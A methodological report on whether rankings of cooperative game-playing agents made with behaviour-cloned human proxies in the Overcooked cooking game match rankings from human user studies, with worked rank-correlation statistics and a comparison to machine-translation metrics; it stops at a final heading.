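# Do agent rankings against human proxies predict rankings with real people?

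## What is a human proxy, and when do two rankings agree?

A human proxy is a computer model that learns from recordings of human behaviour and then takes a person's place as the partner of an artificial agent. Researchers use proxies, mostly in simple cooperative games, to test agents that will later work with people. They usually want to know which of several agents, or versions of one agent, works best with a person it has never met. They could recruit people to play with every candidate, but it is cheaper to pair each candidate with the proxy, rank the candidates by the points they earn, and assume that people would have produced the same ranking.

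*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) shows how a human proxy can save time and money. The team recruited 114 people online to compare five kinds of agent. Each participant played twenty one-minute games in about half an hour and earned $10.74 on average, for a total of some 59 hours and $1,200. A large laboratory can afford that once, but the team also had to choose among many possible designs for its own agent. It tried six sizes for the group of simulated partners that the agent trains with, using a human proxy as the test partner. The average rose from 8.4 soups per game for a group of 4 to 10.6 for a group of 32 and then levelled off, so the team settled on 32 and tested only that version with people.

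Researchers still use human proxies. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored seven training methods with human proxies and then with 40 people. Zero-shot coordination means cooperation with a partner the agent did not meet in training. In *ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit for testing this ability, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rate people as high-cost partners whose games can't be reproduced, and proxies as medium-cost and reproducible. Proxies still have a cost because each one needs human recordings to learn from.

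### The cooking game

Most of the evidence comes from one game, a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built it for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) to test coordination between people and machines. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps while it cooks, transfer the soup to a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns a shared reward of 20, so a team reward of 200 means ten soups. At every timestep, a cook moves up, down, left or right, stands still, or interacts with whatever is in front of them. A game in the 2019 study ran for 400 timesteps, or one minute when a person was playing.

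Each kitchen map is called a layout, and researchers usually rank agents separately on each. Carroll and colleagues created five, and two of them recur throughout the later literature. In Coordination Ring, the walkway forms a loop. The cooks can go round it in either direction equally well, but they block each other if they go opposite ways. Counter Circuit also has a loop, and a cook can make soup alone by walking all the way round it. A pair does better by passing onions across the counter to the pot, but many players don't think of this at first.

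The remaining layouts are Cramped Room, where the cooks easily collide; Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook is better placed for a different job; and Forced Coordination, where neither cook can finish a soup alone. Wang and colleagues found that agents trained with current methods score nearly alike on Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, so on those two layouts there is little difference between agents for a proxy to rank.

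Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that Overcooked is unsuitable for this purpose. They added to training the kinds of states an agent might meet with an unknown partner, and concluded that agents fail with new partners largely because they trained on too few such states, not because of any subtler difficulty in coordinating. If they are right, an Overcooked ranking partly reflects how many kitchen situations each agent met in training. A proxy could still predict how agents rank with real people, but that ranking would be a weaker measure of coordination than it seems.

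### Building the 2019 proxy

Carroll and colleagues first collected games of people playing together. Pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played through a web page for about 1,200 timesteps per game. The researchers discarded games that ended early or scored very low, roughly below what one cook could score alone. That left 12 to 17 games per layout, with 16 for Coordination Ring and 15 for Counter Circuit.

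They then divided each layout's games at random into two halves and split every game into two records, one per player. They trained a model, BC, on one half to serve as a practice partner for new agents. They trained the human proxy on the other half and used it only as a test partner. As with any held-out test in machine learning, the separation matters because an agent that had practised with the proxy would have fitted itself to the proxy's quirks. The split also halved an already small supply of data, and the Counter Circuit proxy was trained on only seven or eight games.

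The method that turns records into a model is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning. The model takes a description of the situation $s_t$ and outputs a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)$ for each of the six actions. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the action that the person took at timestep $t$ and $T$ is the number of recorded timesteps. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to what people did. It contains no term for soups or points, so a model can predict single moves fairly well and still be a poor cook.

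Because recordings were scarce, the researchers described each situation with 64 hand-chosen numbers, such as the relative positions of the other player, the closest onion and the closest ready pot. The network is small, with two layers of 64 units. It has no memory, so the same situation produces the same probabilities whatever the partner did earlier in the game.

The researchers made two more decisions using their own judgement. First, the cloned models sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers wrote a rule that makes a model take a random action once it has stayed in the same position for three or more timesteps. Second, because training gives a slightly different model each time, they trained five models on each half of the data and picked one BC model and one proxy by hand, so that the proxy scored slightly higher than BC. They reasoned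 that a clone usually performs worse than the person it copies, and the proxy was meant to stand in for a person.

When paired with copies of themselves, most of these models scored about as well as an average human in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but significantly worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. So in one of the two layouts that matter most for the later evidence, the proxy played worse than the people it represented. Carroll and colleagues also checked their simulated results with 60 real users and found the same broad trend, though it was weaker.

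Other groups then adopted the proxy as a standard test partner. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, followed the 2019 protocol before testing with people. *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination* (2023) uses the same proxy as a "middle-level" partner, alongside trained agents as expert partners. Strouse and colleagues built their own proxy from five games per layout, again split into halves, with a larger network, and found that they did not need the random-action rule. Because "human proxy" refers to a procedure rather than a specific model, two studies that both report a ranking by proxy may have used different partners.

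### The agents that researchers rank

The tested agents differ mainly in whom they practise with. A self-play agent practises only with copies of itself and tends to settle into one rigid habit. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, Carroll and colleagues saw such agents use the top pot and ignore the bottom one. PPO-BC practises with a behaviour-cloned model of a human. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns from reward by trial and error. Strouse and colleagues call their version of this agent BCP. Carroll and colleagues also tested population-based training (PBT), in which three agents practised with one another and modified copies of the best replaced the worst.

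Later methods try to do without human data by making the simulated partners more varied:

- FCP, or fictitious co-play, is the method of Strouse and colleagues. They trained 32 self-play agents separately, kept each one at three stages (untrained, half-trained and fully trained), and then trained a new agent to play well with the whole collection.
- MEP, from Zhao and colleagues, adds a bonus for unpredictability across the population of partners, and makes the final agent practise more often with the partners it finds hard.
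- HSP, or hidden-utility self-play, comes from Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. Its simulated partners pursue private rewards of their own, so that some of them may insist on cooking tomatoes when onions would pay better.
- COLE repeatedly adds a new strategy that approximates a best response to the ones it already has, as *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes.
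- CoMeDi, from Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, searches for ways of playing that score well among themselves and badly with each other. A further step, mixed-play, keeps partners from faking this difference by deliberate sabotage.

A study usually ranks training methods rather than individual agents. It trains several agents with each method, each from a different random starting point, and averages their results.

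### Proxy score and human score

Yu and colleagues supply a notation that makes the comparison exact. Let $J(A,h)$ be the team reward that agent $A$ can expect in a game with partner $h$. People play in many ways, and $P$ is the unknown distribution of those ways in the population of interest. The human score of $A$ is the average over that population,

$$S_{\text{human}}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim P}\,[\,J(A,h)\,],$$

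and the proxy score puts a constructed distribution $\hat P$ in its place:

$$S_{\text{proxy}}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat h \sim \hat P}\,[\,J(A,\hat h)\,].$$

Sarkar and colleagues state their own training goal in the same form, and note that drawing partners from real users during training may cost too much. With the 2019 proxy, $\hat P$ is a single model per layout. The proxy score therefore averages over repeated games with one imitation model, while the human score averages over many people with different skills and habits.

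Researchers have to estimate both quantities. This is easy in simulation, where Carroll and colleagues ran 100 games for each result and trained each agent from five starting points. But their human study had 60 people, each assigned to one of three kinds of agent, so each human score came from about twenty people. Researchers also partly choose the population $P$. The same team excluded 41 games in which participants did nothing, stopped early, or mostly got in the agent's way to see what would happen. People who behave like that are also part of the public, and including their games would have changed the human score.

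### Measuring agreement between two orders

Agents can be ranked by human score or by proxy score. A rank reversal is a pair of agents whose order differs between the two rankings. Two coefficients summarise how well the rankings match, and both run from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly opposite ones.

Spearman's coefficient works from the distance that each agent moves. If agent $i$ holds places that differ by $d_i$ in the two orders, and there are $n$ agents without ties, then

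$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Kendall's coefficient works from pairs. Among the $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs, let $C$ be the number that stand the same way round in both orders and $D$ the number of rank reversals. Then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Suppose people rank three agents A, B, C from best to worst, and the proxy scores rank them B, A, C. A and B each move one place and C stays put, so the squared rank differences add up to 2, and Spearman's coefficient is $1 - 12/24 = 0.5$. Two of the three pairs (A–C and B–C) keep their order and one (A–B) reverses, so Kendall's coefficient is $(2-1)/3$, or about 0.33.

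| Order by proxy score (people: A, B, C) | Rank reversals | Spearman | Kendall | Same winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | yes |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | no |
| B, C, A | 2 | −0.5 | −0.33 | no |
| C, A, B | 2 | −0.5 | −0.33 | no |
| C, B, A | 3 | −1 | −1 | no |

Wang and colleagues use Spearman's coefficient for their comparison with people. It squares the difference between each agent's two ranks, so one large shift lowers it more than several small ones. Suppose the best of five agents drops to third place and the next two move up. This reverses two pairs, giving a Kendall coefficient of 0.6 and a Spearman coefficient of 0.7. If two separate pairs of neighbours swap places instead, there are again two reversals and Kendall's coefficient is still 0.6, but Spearman's is 0.8. A Spearman value from one study is therefore not directly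 comparable with a Kendall value from another.

Neither coefficient accounts for the size of the gaps between scores. Reversing two adjacent agents lowers the coefficient by the same amount whether their scores differ by a fraction of a soup or by five soups, though the first reversal may be noise and the second a serious error. Averaging over layouts can also hide differences between them. An agent can rank first on the average of five kitchens but third in the one where somebody means to use it, so it makes sense to compare the rankings layout by layout.

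### Score, order and winner

A proxy can match human results in one respect and miss in others. Suppose agents A, B and C score 200, 160 and 100 points with people. If they score 120, 90 and 40 with a proxy, the proxy ranks them correctly but underestimates every score by at least 60 points. A second proxy gives scores of 165, 170 and 100, which are off by only 15 points on average but put B first instead of A. A third gives 150, 80 and 120, which correctly puts A first but reverses B and C.

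Matching absolute scores is the most demanding target, and few studies of this kind set up their tests so that it can be checked. Strouse and colleagues ran games of 540 timesteps with their proxy and 300 timesteps with people, so the rankings can be compared but the raw numbers of soups cannot. Kang and colleagues divide all scores on a layout by what a self-play agent earns there with its own copy. This preserves the ranking on each layout and makes results from different layouts easier to compare, but it does not make a proxy play at a human level.

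Researchers who propose a new method usually care about which method ranks first. Kang and colleagues report that their method came first on all five layouts, both with the proxies and with people. The two rankings therefore agree on the winner, but they could still disagree to any extent about the other six methods. Knowing the winner may be enough for a team that will release only one agent. A team that uses the proxy to draw up a shortlist for a human trial, as Strouse and colleagues did, can tolerate a wrong winner as long as the shortlist includes the agent people would have ranked first. Someone who wants to learn which training ideas help needs the whole order, including the lowest-ranked methods.

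The harm from a wrong ranking also depends on the gap between the agents' scores with people. In the example with the livelier proxy, a team that trusts the proxy's ranking releases the agent that scores 160 points with people instead of the one that scores 200, so its users make two fewer soups per game. If the two agents had scored 200 and 198 with people, the reversal and both coefficients would have been the same, but users would not have noticed the difference.

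## How well have proxy and human rankings matched where both were measured?

Where researchers have measured both rankings, the human proxy has usually placed the weak agents correctly and often picked the right winner. But it did badly at ordering the strong agents in the most detailed comparison, ZSC-Eval, in which Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods with a human proxy and with people and published both rankings. ZSC-Eval also lists eight Overcooked projects that had used both kinds of partner. Researchers on such projects usually want to show that a new method beats its rivals, so they report which method won with each kind of partner and seldom measure how well the two rankings match.

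### Five methods in two kitchens

Wang and colleagues recruited 152 people through a university platform and kept valid data from 145, aged 18 to 35, of whom 70 had played the commercial game. Each person played with seven agents in two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, making 14 games of about a minute each. The researchers shuffled the order of the kitchens and agents, and identified the agents only by hat colour. They offered a bonus of 5 yuan for scoring 160 or more with any agent in a kitchen. Because every participant played with every agent, an unusually good player raised all seven agents' scores without giving any of them an advantage.

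Five of the seven agents were self-play, FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE. The other two were TrajeDi, which trains with partners chosen to produce different sequences of play, and E3T, whose training partner mixes the agent's own policy with random moves. The published comparison covers only the first five:

| Kitchen | Test partner | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
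| Coordination Ring | Human proxy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Counter Circuit | People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Counter Circuit | Human proxy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

On Coordination Ring, HSP and FCP swap second and third place and everything else stays put, which gives a Spearman coefficient of 0.90. On Counter Circuit, HSP and MEP each move two places. Their squared rank differences are 4 and 4, the other three are zero, and so

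$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{5\,(5^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{48}{120} = 0.60.$$

The proxy made a serious error at the top of the ranking, placing the three best methods in the reverse of the human order. It ranked MEP first, FCP second and HSP third, while the ranking with people was HSP, FCP, MEP. The coefficient of 0.60 suggests moderate agreement, but it is positive only because both rankings place COLE fourth and self-play last.

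The five agents form ten pairs in each of the two kitchens, and the proxy ranking agreed with the human ranking on 16 of these 20 pairs. It agreed on all 14 pairs that include COLE or self-play, but on only two of the six pairs among HSP, MEP and FCP. Guessing would have got three of those six right on average.

Self-play is an easy case because researchers have known since 2019 that self-play agents do badly with unfamiliar partners. Without it, the same formula gives 0.80 on Coordination Ring and 0.20 on Counter Circuit for the remaining four methods. A team that already knew to avoid self-play would have learned little from this proxy about how the other methods rank on Counter Circuit.

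In the printed ranks, the proxy's order on Counter Circuit (MEP, FCP, HSP, COLE, self-play) is the same as the human order on Coordination Ring. Reusing that human order would therefore have predicted the human order on Counter Circuit exactly as well as the proxy did. Between Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, HSP rose from third to first with people but fell from second to third with the proxy. The proxy therefore did not predict the change between kitchens that mattered most for choosing an agent.

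The size of the mistake is harder to judge because the printed ranks leave out the gaps between scores. The comparison also omits TrajeDi and E3T, and including them would have given 21 pairs of agents per kitchen instead of 10. When Wang and colleagues ranked all seven agents with their own simulated partners, across a wider set of kitchens, TrajeDi finished fourth more often than in any other position. A middle-ranked agent has close competitors above and below it, so including TrajeDi could have raised or lowered the coefficients.

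Wang and colleagues were also proposing a replacement for the proxy, so a poor result for it would have helped their case. Their own simulated partners reproduced the human ranking exactly on Counter Circuit but did no better than the proxy on Coordination Ring. The ranks show no sign that they treated the proxy unfairly, but another team has more reason to be neutral about it.

### The 2019 user study

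The earliest comparison, by Carroll and colleagues, had fewer agents. In simulation, they paired their proxy with self-play, PBT and PPO-BC agents, with the behaviour-cloned model BC and, on two layouts, with agents that plan by search. PPO-BC scored higher than self-play and PBT, and BC tended to score in between. People played only with the self-play, PBT and PPO-BC agents, so the study can't show whether BC would also have ranked in the middle with people.

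Each of the 60 users played with only one type of agent, on all five layouts. This design prevents people from carrying habits from one agent to the next, but it makes each agent's score depend partly on which people happened to play with it.

PPO-BC came first overall with real people, as it had with the proxy. Agent type had a statistically significant effect on reward (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), and PPO-BC scored significantly higher than both self-play (p = 0.01) and PBT (p < 0.01). But its lead was smaller than in simulation. It beat both rivals in three of the five layouts and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Carroll and colleagues write that it did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where BC was a very poor model of people and PPO-BC had therefore been trained for the wrong partner behavior.

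Those are also the two layouts where most of the cloned models scored well below an average human. In both the 2019 study and ZSC-Eval, results with people on Counter Circuit departed from the simpler pattern in simulation. Models that imitate people poorly may well produce unreliable rankings, but two studies of the same layout aren't enough to separate that explanation from the difficulty of the layout itself.

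The 2019 match is less exact than it looks. One reason is that the researchers excluded 41 games. Putting those games back makes the group of players less selective, and PPO-BC still came first, but with less certainty. It scored significantly higher than PBT, but its lead over self-play just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

Second, the people and the proxy played with slightly different agents. After the user study, Carroll and colleagues improved the training settings and reran the simulations, but did not repeat the games with people. This change could explain part of why PPO-BC's lead was larger with the proxy than with people. The study is good evidence that training with a human model helped in both tests, but weaker evidence about how much a proxy exaggerates the benefit.

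### With and without GAMMA

Researchers often want to know whether adding a component to an existing method improves it, rather than how a whole field of methods ranks. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested one such addition, GAMMA, with both a proxy and people. GAMMA takes the simulated partners that another method has produced and uses them to generate many more.

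The team first records games between the existing partners, then uses them to train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn together. The encoder compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers that describe how a player behaves, and the decoder predicts the player's next action from those numbers and the play so far. The team then draws new sets of numbers at random, and each set makes the decoder play in a slightly different style. The agent in training plays every game with a newly drawn partner, and some of these partners have styles between those of the original ones.

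Liang and colleagues tested FCP, CoMeDi and MEP with and without GAMMA. With the proxy, adding GAMMA raised each method's score or left it about the same on all six layouts. The largest gains came on the two most complicated layouts, Counter Circuit and the new Multi-strategy Counter. In Multi-strategy Counter, the cooks can make onion or tomato soup, and a cook who puts the wrong ingredient in the pot can spoil the dish.

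The researchers then tested nine agents on those two layouts with 80 people recruited through the crowd-work site Prolific. The agents were the six just described and three trained with human data, which the team had left out of the main proxy comparison because such agents can exploit a cloned partner. Games lasted 60 seconds and came in random order. The team had trained each kind of agent five times from different starting points and picked one of the five at random for each game, so that a single lucky training run could not decide the result.

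| Layout | Method | Human score without GAMMA | Human score with GAMMA | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | FCP | 26.2 | 57.9 | < 0.001 |
| Counter Circuit | CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | < 0.001 |
| Counter Circuit | MEP | 76.2 | 81.1 | 0.639 |
| Multi-strategy Counter | FCP | 34.4 | 65.4 | < 0.001 |
| Multi-strategy Counter | CoMeDi | 27.1 | 34.7 | 0.003 |
| Multi-strategy Counter | MEP | 64.0 | 88.3 | < 0.001 |

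All six differences favour GAMMA, as the proxy results had suggested, and five are statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The exception is MEP on Counter Circuit, where the average rose by about five points, which is not good evidence of a real difference (p = 0.639). MEP was already the strongest of the three methods in that kitchen, so GAMMA had less to improve. A team that added GAMMA to MEP there because of a proxy score might have gained nothing with people, though it probably wouldn't have lost anything.

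The proxy did better here than with the strong methods in ZSC-Eval, but its task was easier because each comparison sets a method against an extended version of itself, and four of the six gains with people are larger than 15 points. These with-and-without comparisons cover only three of the fifteen possible pairs of agents on each layout. They don't show, for example, whether the proxy would also have ranked MEP above FCP with GAMMA on Counter Circuit, where people scored 76.2 and 57.9 respectively.

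Simulated tests may also catch some large failures with people. The best agent in the human study was a version of GAMMA adjusted with a small amount of human data. In an earlier round of tests with people, Liang and colleagues compared two ways of making that adjustment: retraining the whole autoencoder or only the decoder. Retraining the whole autoencoder gave a higher score on Counter Circuit (91.8 against 82.8) but a much lower one on Multi-strategy Counter (34.1 against 103.8). The fully retrained version also did poorly in simulated tests. The researchers suggest using simulated scores to choose between the two methods, which seems sound for a failure this large.

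### Two new methods in 2026

The newest comparisons include more recent agents, but the clearest result in each is again which agent came first. Kang and colleagues tested State Blocking, which creates varied training partners by penalising them for approaching selected situations, so that they have to find other ways to make the soup. They compared it with self-play, FCP, MEP, E3T, GAMMA and cross-environment cooperation (CEC), which trains a self-play agent on a huge range of generated kitchens.

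The 40 participants played 60-second games without knowing which method had trained their partner. The team balanced the order of presentation and drew the agents from five training runs per method. Kang and colleagues report that State Blocking ranked first on all five layouts with both proxy and human partners, while the older methods did well only on particular layouts. They chart the scores but do not say whether each older method did well on the same layouts with both kinds of partner.

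When the winner is far ahead, agreement between proxy and human rankings on who won is weaker evidence that proxies predict human results. Kang and colleagues also paired each agent with agents from other training runs of the same method. State Blocking's average score was far above the next best method's on Coordination Ring (316 to 175) and Counter Circuit (168 to 107), so it might have won with almost any sensible test partner. The margins were smaller in Cramped Room (256 to 227) and Forced Coordination (160 to 140), so the match between proxy and human results in those kitchens is more informative.

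In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested cross-environment co-play (CECP). They trained a population of self-play agents across many generated kitchens and kept versions from early, middle and late in training. They then trained a new agent with that whole population, again across many kitchens. The new agent also had to predict what the game would look like one step later, which it can do well only by anticipating its partner's moves.

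CECP outperformed the other methods with human proxies on the five original layouts. The researchers then recruited 73 people through Prolific to play on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Each participant played 200 timesteps with each of six agents: CECP, CEC, FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE, which rewards an agent for working out what kind of partner it has. CECP also scored significantly higher than the other five with people.

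This match is notable because the agents were trained very differently. Zhang and colleagues kept the five original layouts out of the training of CECP and CEC, but trained the older methods separately on each one. An agent that had not trained on the layouts still ranked first with both the proxy and people, although a proxy could easily have favoured agents that had. Below first place, Zhang and colleagues chart average scores but do not compare the two rankings.

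Published papers may also overstate how often the same method wins with both proxies and people. In the GAMMA, State Blocking and CECP studies, the winner with people was the researchers' own method. A team whose new method wins with the proxy but loses with people has a much less appealing result to publish, and may improve the method before publishing. Nobody has counted how often this happens.

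### The paired results together

Wang and colleagues published the Spearman coefficients in the table below. The Kendall coefficients are calculated from their printed ranks. Coordination Ring has one reversed pair out of ten, which gives (9 − 1)/10, and Counter Circuit has three, which gives (7 − 3)/10. The other studies present their proxy scores in charts, so the table gives only the agreement described in those papers.

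| Study | People | Agents compared both ways | Kitchens with people | Spearman | Kendall | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 145 | 5 | Coordination Ring | 0.90 | 0.80 | Same winner |
| Wang and colleagues | 145 | 5 | Counter Circuit | 0.60 | 0.40 | Different winner; top three reversed |
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | 3 | All five original layouts | – | – | Same winner overall, with a smaller lead |
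| Liang and colleagues | 80 | 6, as three pairs | Counter Circuit, Multi-strategy Counter | – | – | GAMMA helps; one of six human gains not significant |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | 7 | All five original layouts | – | – | Same winner on each |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 6 | Coordination Ring, Counter Circuit | – | – | Same winner |

The two rows with coefficients come from the same participants in a single study, and each coefficient covers only five agents. That is too little data to estimate how well proxies typically rank agents, and averaging the two coefficients to 0.75 would suggest more precision than the data support. The rows without coefficients are more favourable to the proxy, but they are also easier tests. A proxy can identify a winner that leads by a wide margin, or confirm that an addition helps, and still make many mistakes lower in the ranking.

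### Human rankings move too

A proxy can be compared with "the human ranking" only if that ranking is reasonably stable. On Counter Circuit, two studies with people ranked two of the best-known methods, FCP and MEP, in opposite orders. Participants in ZSC-Eval scored higher with FCP than with MEP, while those in the study by Liang and colleagues averaged 76.2 with MEP and only 26.2 with FCP. The ZSC-Eval proxy ranked MEP above FCP, which disagrees with the human results in its own study but matches those in the other.

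One group of participants came through a university and the other through a crowd-work site. The agents also differed, though they shared names. Wang and colleagues reimplemented all the methods and added rules to stop agents from repeatedly bumping into counters or making other useless moves. Liang and colleagues built their FCP population from eight self-play agents instead of the original 32. Either difference could change the ranking. A published human ranking of "FCP" and "MEP" is therefore a poor check on a proxy unless the same trained agents played with both the humans and the proxy.

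The kitchen matters at least as much. Ranking the nine agents in the GAMMA study by average score with people gives a Spearman correlation of 0.58 between two kitchens of similar design, Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. PPO-BC moved the furthest, from eighth place to third, and plain MEP dropped from third to sixth. Since human rankings changed this much between layouts, a proxy ranking from one layout can't be expected to hold on another.

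The proxies are less independent than the number of studies suggests. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on recordings from Carroll and colleagues' 2019 study, and Kang and colleagues used demonstrations from the same collection. Liang and colleagues also used it for the original layouts, but recorded 38 new games for Multi-strategy Counter. For Counter Circuit, the collection has only 15 usable games between pairs of people. If those players cooked in an unusual way, the studies from 2024 and 2026 share the same flaw, and their agreement supports proxies in general less strongly than agreement across separately recorded groups of players would.

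## How much can a correlation over a handful of agents show?

ZSC-Eval reports two coefficients for the human proxy, 0.90 on Coordination Ring and 0.60 on Counter Circuit, each based on only five agents. Two rankings of five agents can agree fairly well by chance, and Wang and colleagues give neither a margin of error nor a p-value. The p-values, intervals and recalculated coefficients below were calculated for this report from the ranks and scores in the published papers.

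### What luck alone would give

There are 120 ways to order five agents. A proxy that ranked them at random would be equally likely to produce each order, so the chance of reaching a given coefficient is the number of orders that reach it, divided by 120. For five agents, Spearman's coefficient is $\rho = 1 - S/20$, where $S$ is the sum of the squared rank differences. The coefficient is 0.90 or more only if $S$ is 2 or less. Only five orders meet that condition: the human order and the four that swap one pair of adjacent agents.

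| Spearman coefficient of at least | Orders out of 120 | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 0.90 | 5 | 4.2% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 6.7% |
| 0.70 | 14 | 11.7% |
| 0.60 | 21 | 17.5% |

A random ranking would therefore match people at least as well as the proxy did on Counter Circuit more than one time in six. The result on Coordination Ring is less likely to arise by chance, but it only just passes the usual 5% threshold, and only if the test counts agreement alone. If the test also counts equally strong disagreement, the chance doubles to 8.3%, and with five agents only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would be significant.

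The two kitchens together are better evidence than either alone. If a proxy ranked the agents at random and independently in each kitchen, its squared rank differences would total 10 or less across both, as they did in ZSC-Eval, only 1.7% of the time. So the proxy probably carried some information about the human rankings. But that information may be the same in both kitchens, because any test partner that exposes self-play as weak will agree more closely with the human rankings in each.

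### How an easy loser raises the coefficient

The coefficients fall to 0.20 on Counter Circuit and 0.80 on Coordination Ring without self-play because the formula divides the sum of squared rank differences by a number that grows roughly with the cube of $n$. An agent that comes last in both orders adds nothing to that sum but increases $n$, so including it makes the same ranking errors lower the coefficient less.

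On Counter Circuit, the coefficient depends heavily on how many weaker agents stand below HSP, FCP and MEP, the three that the proxy reversed:

| Agents compared on Counter Circuit | Spearman |
|---|---|
| HSP, FCP and MEP only | −1.00 |
| With COLE | 0.20 |
| With COLE and self-play | 0.60 |
| With one more agent that is last both ways | 0.77 |
| With two more agents that are last both ways | 0.86 |

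The last two rows are hypothetical. A researcher could produce them by adding two barely trained agents to the study, and the proxy would be no better at telling good agents apart.

Excluding self-play also makes luck a more plausible explanation. Four agents can be ranked in 24 orders, of which 11 (46%) give a coefficient of 0.20 or more and 4 (17%) give 0.80 or more. Random guessing would do at least as well as the proxy across the two kitchens combined about 15% of the time, compared with 1.7% when self-play is included. Most of the statistical evidence for the proxy in ZSC-Eval therefore comes from self-play, an agent already known to be weak.

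The evidence against the proxy is also weak. A random ordering of three agents will exactly reverse the human order one time in six, so the result on Counter Circuit doesn't prove that proxies generally mislead about strong agents.

Machine translation researchers have met the same problem on a larger scale. They use automatic metrics as a cheap substitute for human judges, and a yearly conference checks how well each metric's scores correlate with human ratings of the competing systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined the 2019 results. For English to German translation, a metric called YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores over 22 systems. Two of those systems were far worse than the rest, and without them the correlation fell to −0.01, so the metric's scores separated very bad systems from the others but were no guide to how the others ranked.

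Their figures are Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves and so are more sensitive than Spearman's coefficient to a system that scores far below the rest. Removing a weak system can raise the correlation as well as lower it. Most metrics overrated one poor Gujarati-to-English translation system, and without it the correlation for BLEU, the best-known metric, rose from 0.83 to 0.97. Leaving that system out would have hidden the metrics' error. A study should therefore report the coefficient both with and without its weakest agent.

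Mathur and colleagues also show how erratic a correlation over a very small group can be. Among German-to-English systems, BLEU's correlation with human judgments was perfect for the systems ranked second to fifth but −1 for the top four, although the two groups differ by only one system. Each language pair typically had 10 to 15 systems, which they judged too few to tell whether metrics become less reliable as systems improve, and the comparison in ZSC-Eval has only five agents.

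### Would other people give the same order?

The human ranking is also an estimate, although the calculations so far have treated it as fixed. The human scores that Liang and colleagues published for GAMMA give some idea of how stable such an estimate is.

The agents' ranking changes a lot between kitchens, as the correlation of 0.58 between Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter showed. But even with nine agents, a single agent can have a large effect on the correlation. Removing PPO-BC raises it to 0.79.

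The ranking of agents by their results with people looks much steadier within a single layout. Liang and colleagues' appendix includes an older table of human results, labelled outdated in its caption. Six agents appear in both this table and the final one: FCP, CoMeDi and PPO-BC, each with and without GAMMA. (Both tables also list a version of GAMMA adjusted with human data, but the team built the older version on FCP partners and the newer one on MEP partners, so they are different agents.) On each layout, the old and new rankings differ by one swap of neighbours, which gives a Spearman coefficient of 0.94. Two random rankings of six agents would agree at least this closely less than 1% of the time.

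The scores were less steady than the rankings. The six agents averaged about 11 points less in the final table than in the old one on Counter Circuit, and about 9 points less on Multi-strategy Counter. People in the two rounds evidently played at different levels, but the agents ranked in nearly the same order.

The paper does not state whether the two tables come from independent groups of participants. If some games count in both, 0.94 overstates how well two separate groups would agree. Retraining the agents between rounds would have made it understate that agreement, because the second group would have played with slightly different partners. The figure is a useful first estimate, but it can't replace a planned repeat of the study.

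### Near-ties

Both swaps in rank between the old and final tables involve agents with nearly equal scores in the final table. On Counter Circuit, PPO-BC with GAMMA averaged 59.7 and FCP with GAMMA 57.9. On Multi-strategy Counter, CoMeDi with GAMMA averaged 34.7 and plain FCP 34.4. The second gap is about one soup every fifty games, but it still counts as a full place in the ranking.

Near-ties can change a correlation considerably. Suppose that agents within three points of each other in the final GAMMA results could equally well have finished in either order. That affects three agents on Counter Circuit and two pairs on Multi-strategy Counter. Depending on the order of those agents, the correlation of 0.58 between the two kitchens could have been anywhere from 0.33 to 0.63.

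The translation conference originally used Spearman's coefficient but dropped it in 2014, partly because many systems had very similar scores and the coefficient heavily penalised any metric that ordered them differently from people. It switched to Pearson's coefficient, which penalises small differences less but is more sensitive to outliers, as the results for YiSi-2 later showed. Neither coefficient solves both problems, so a study needs to show the gaps between scores whichever one it uses.

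### The best score a perfect proxy could get

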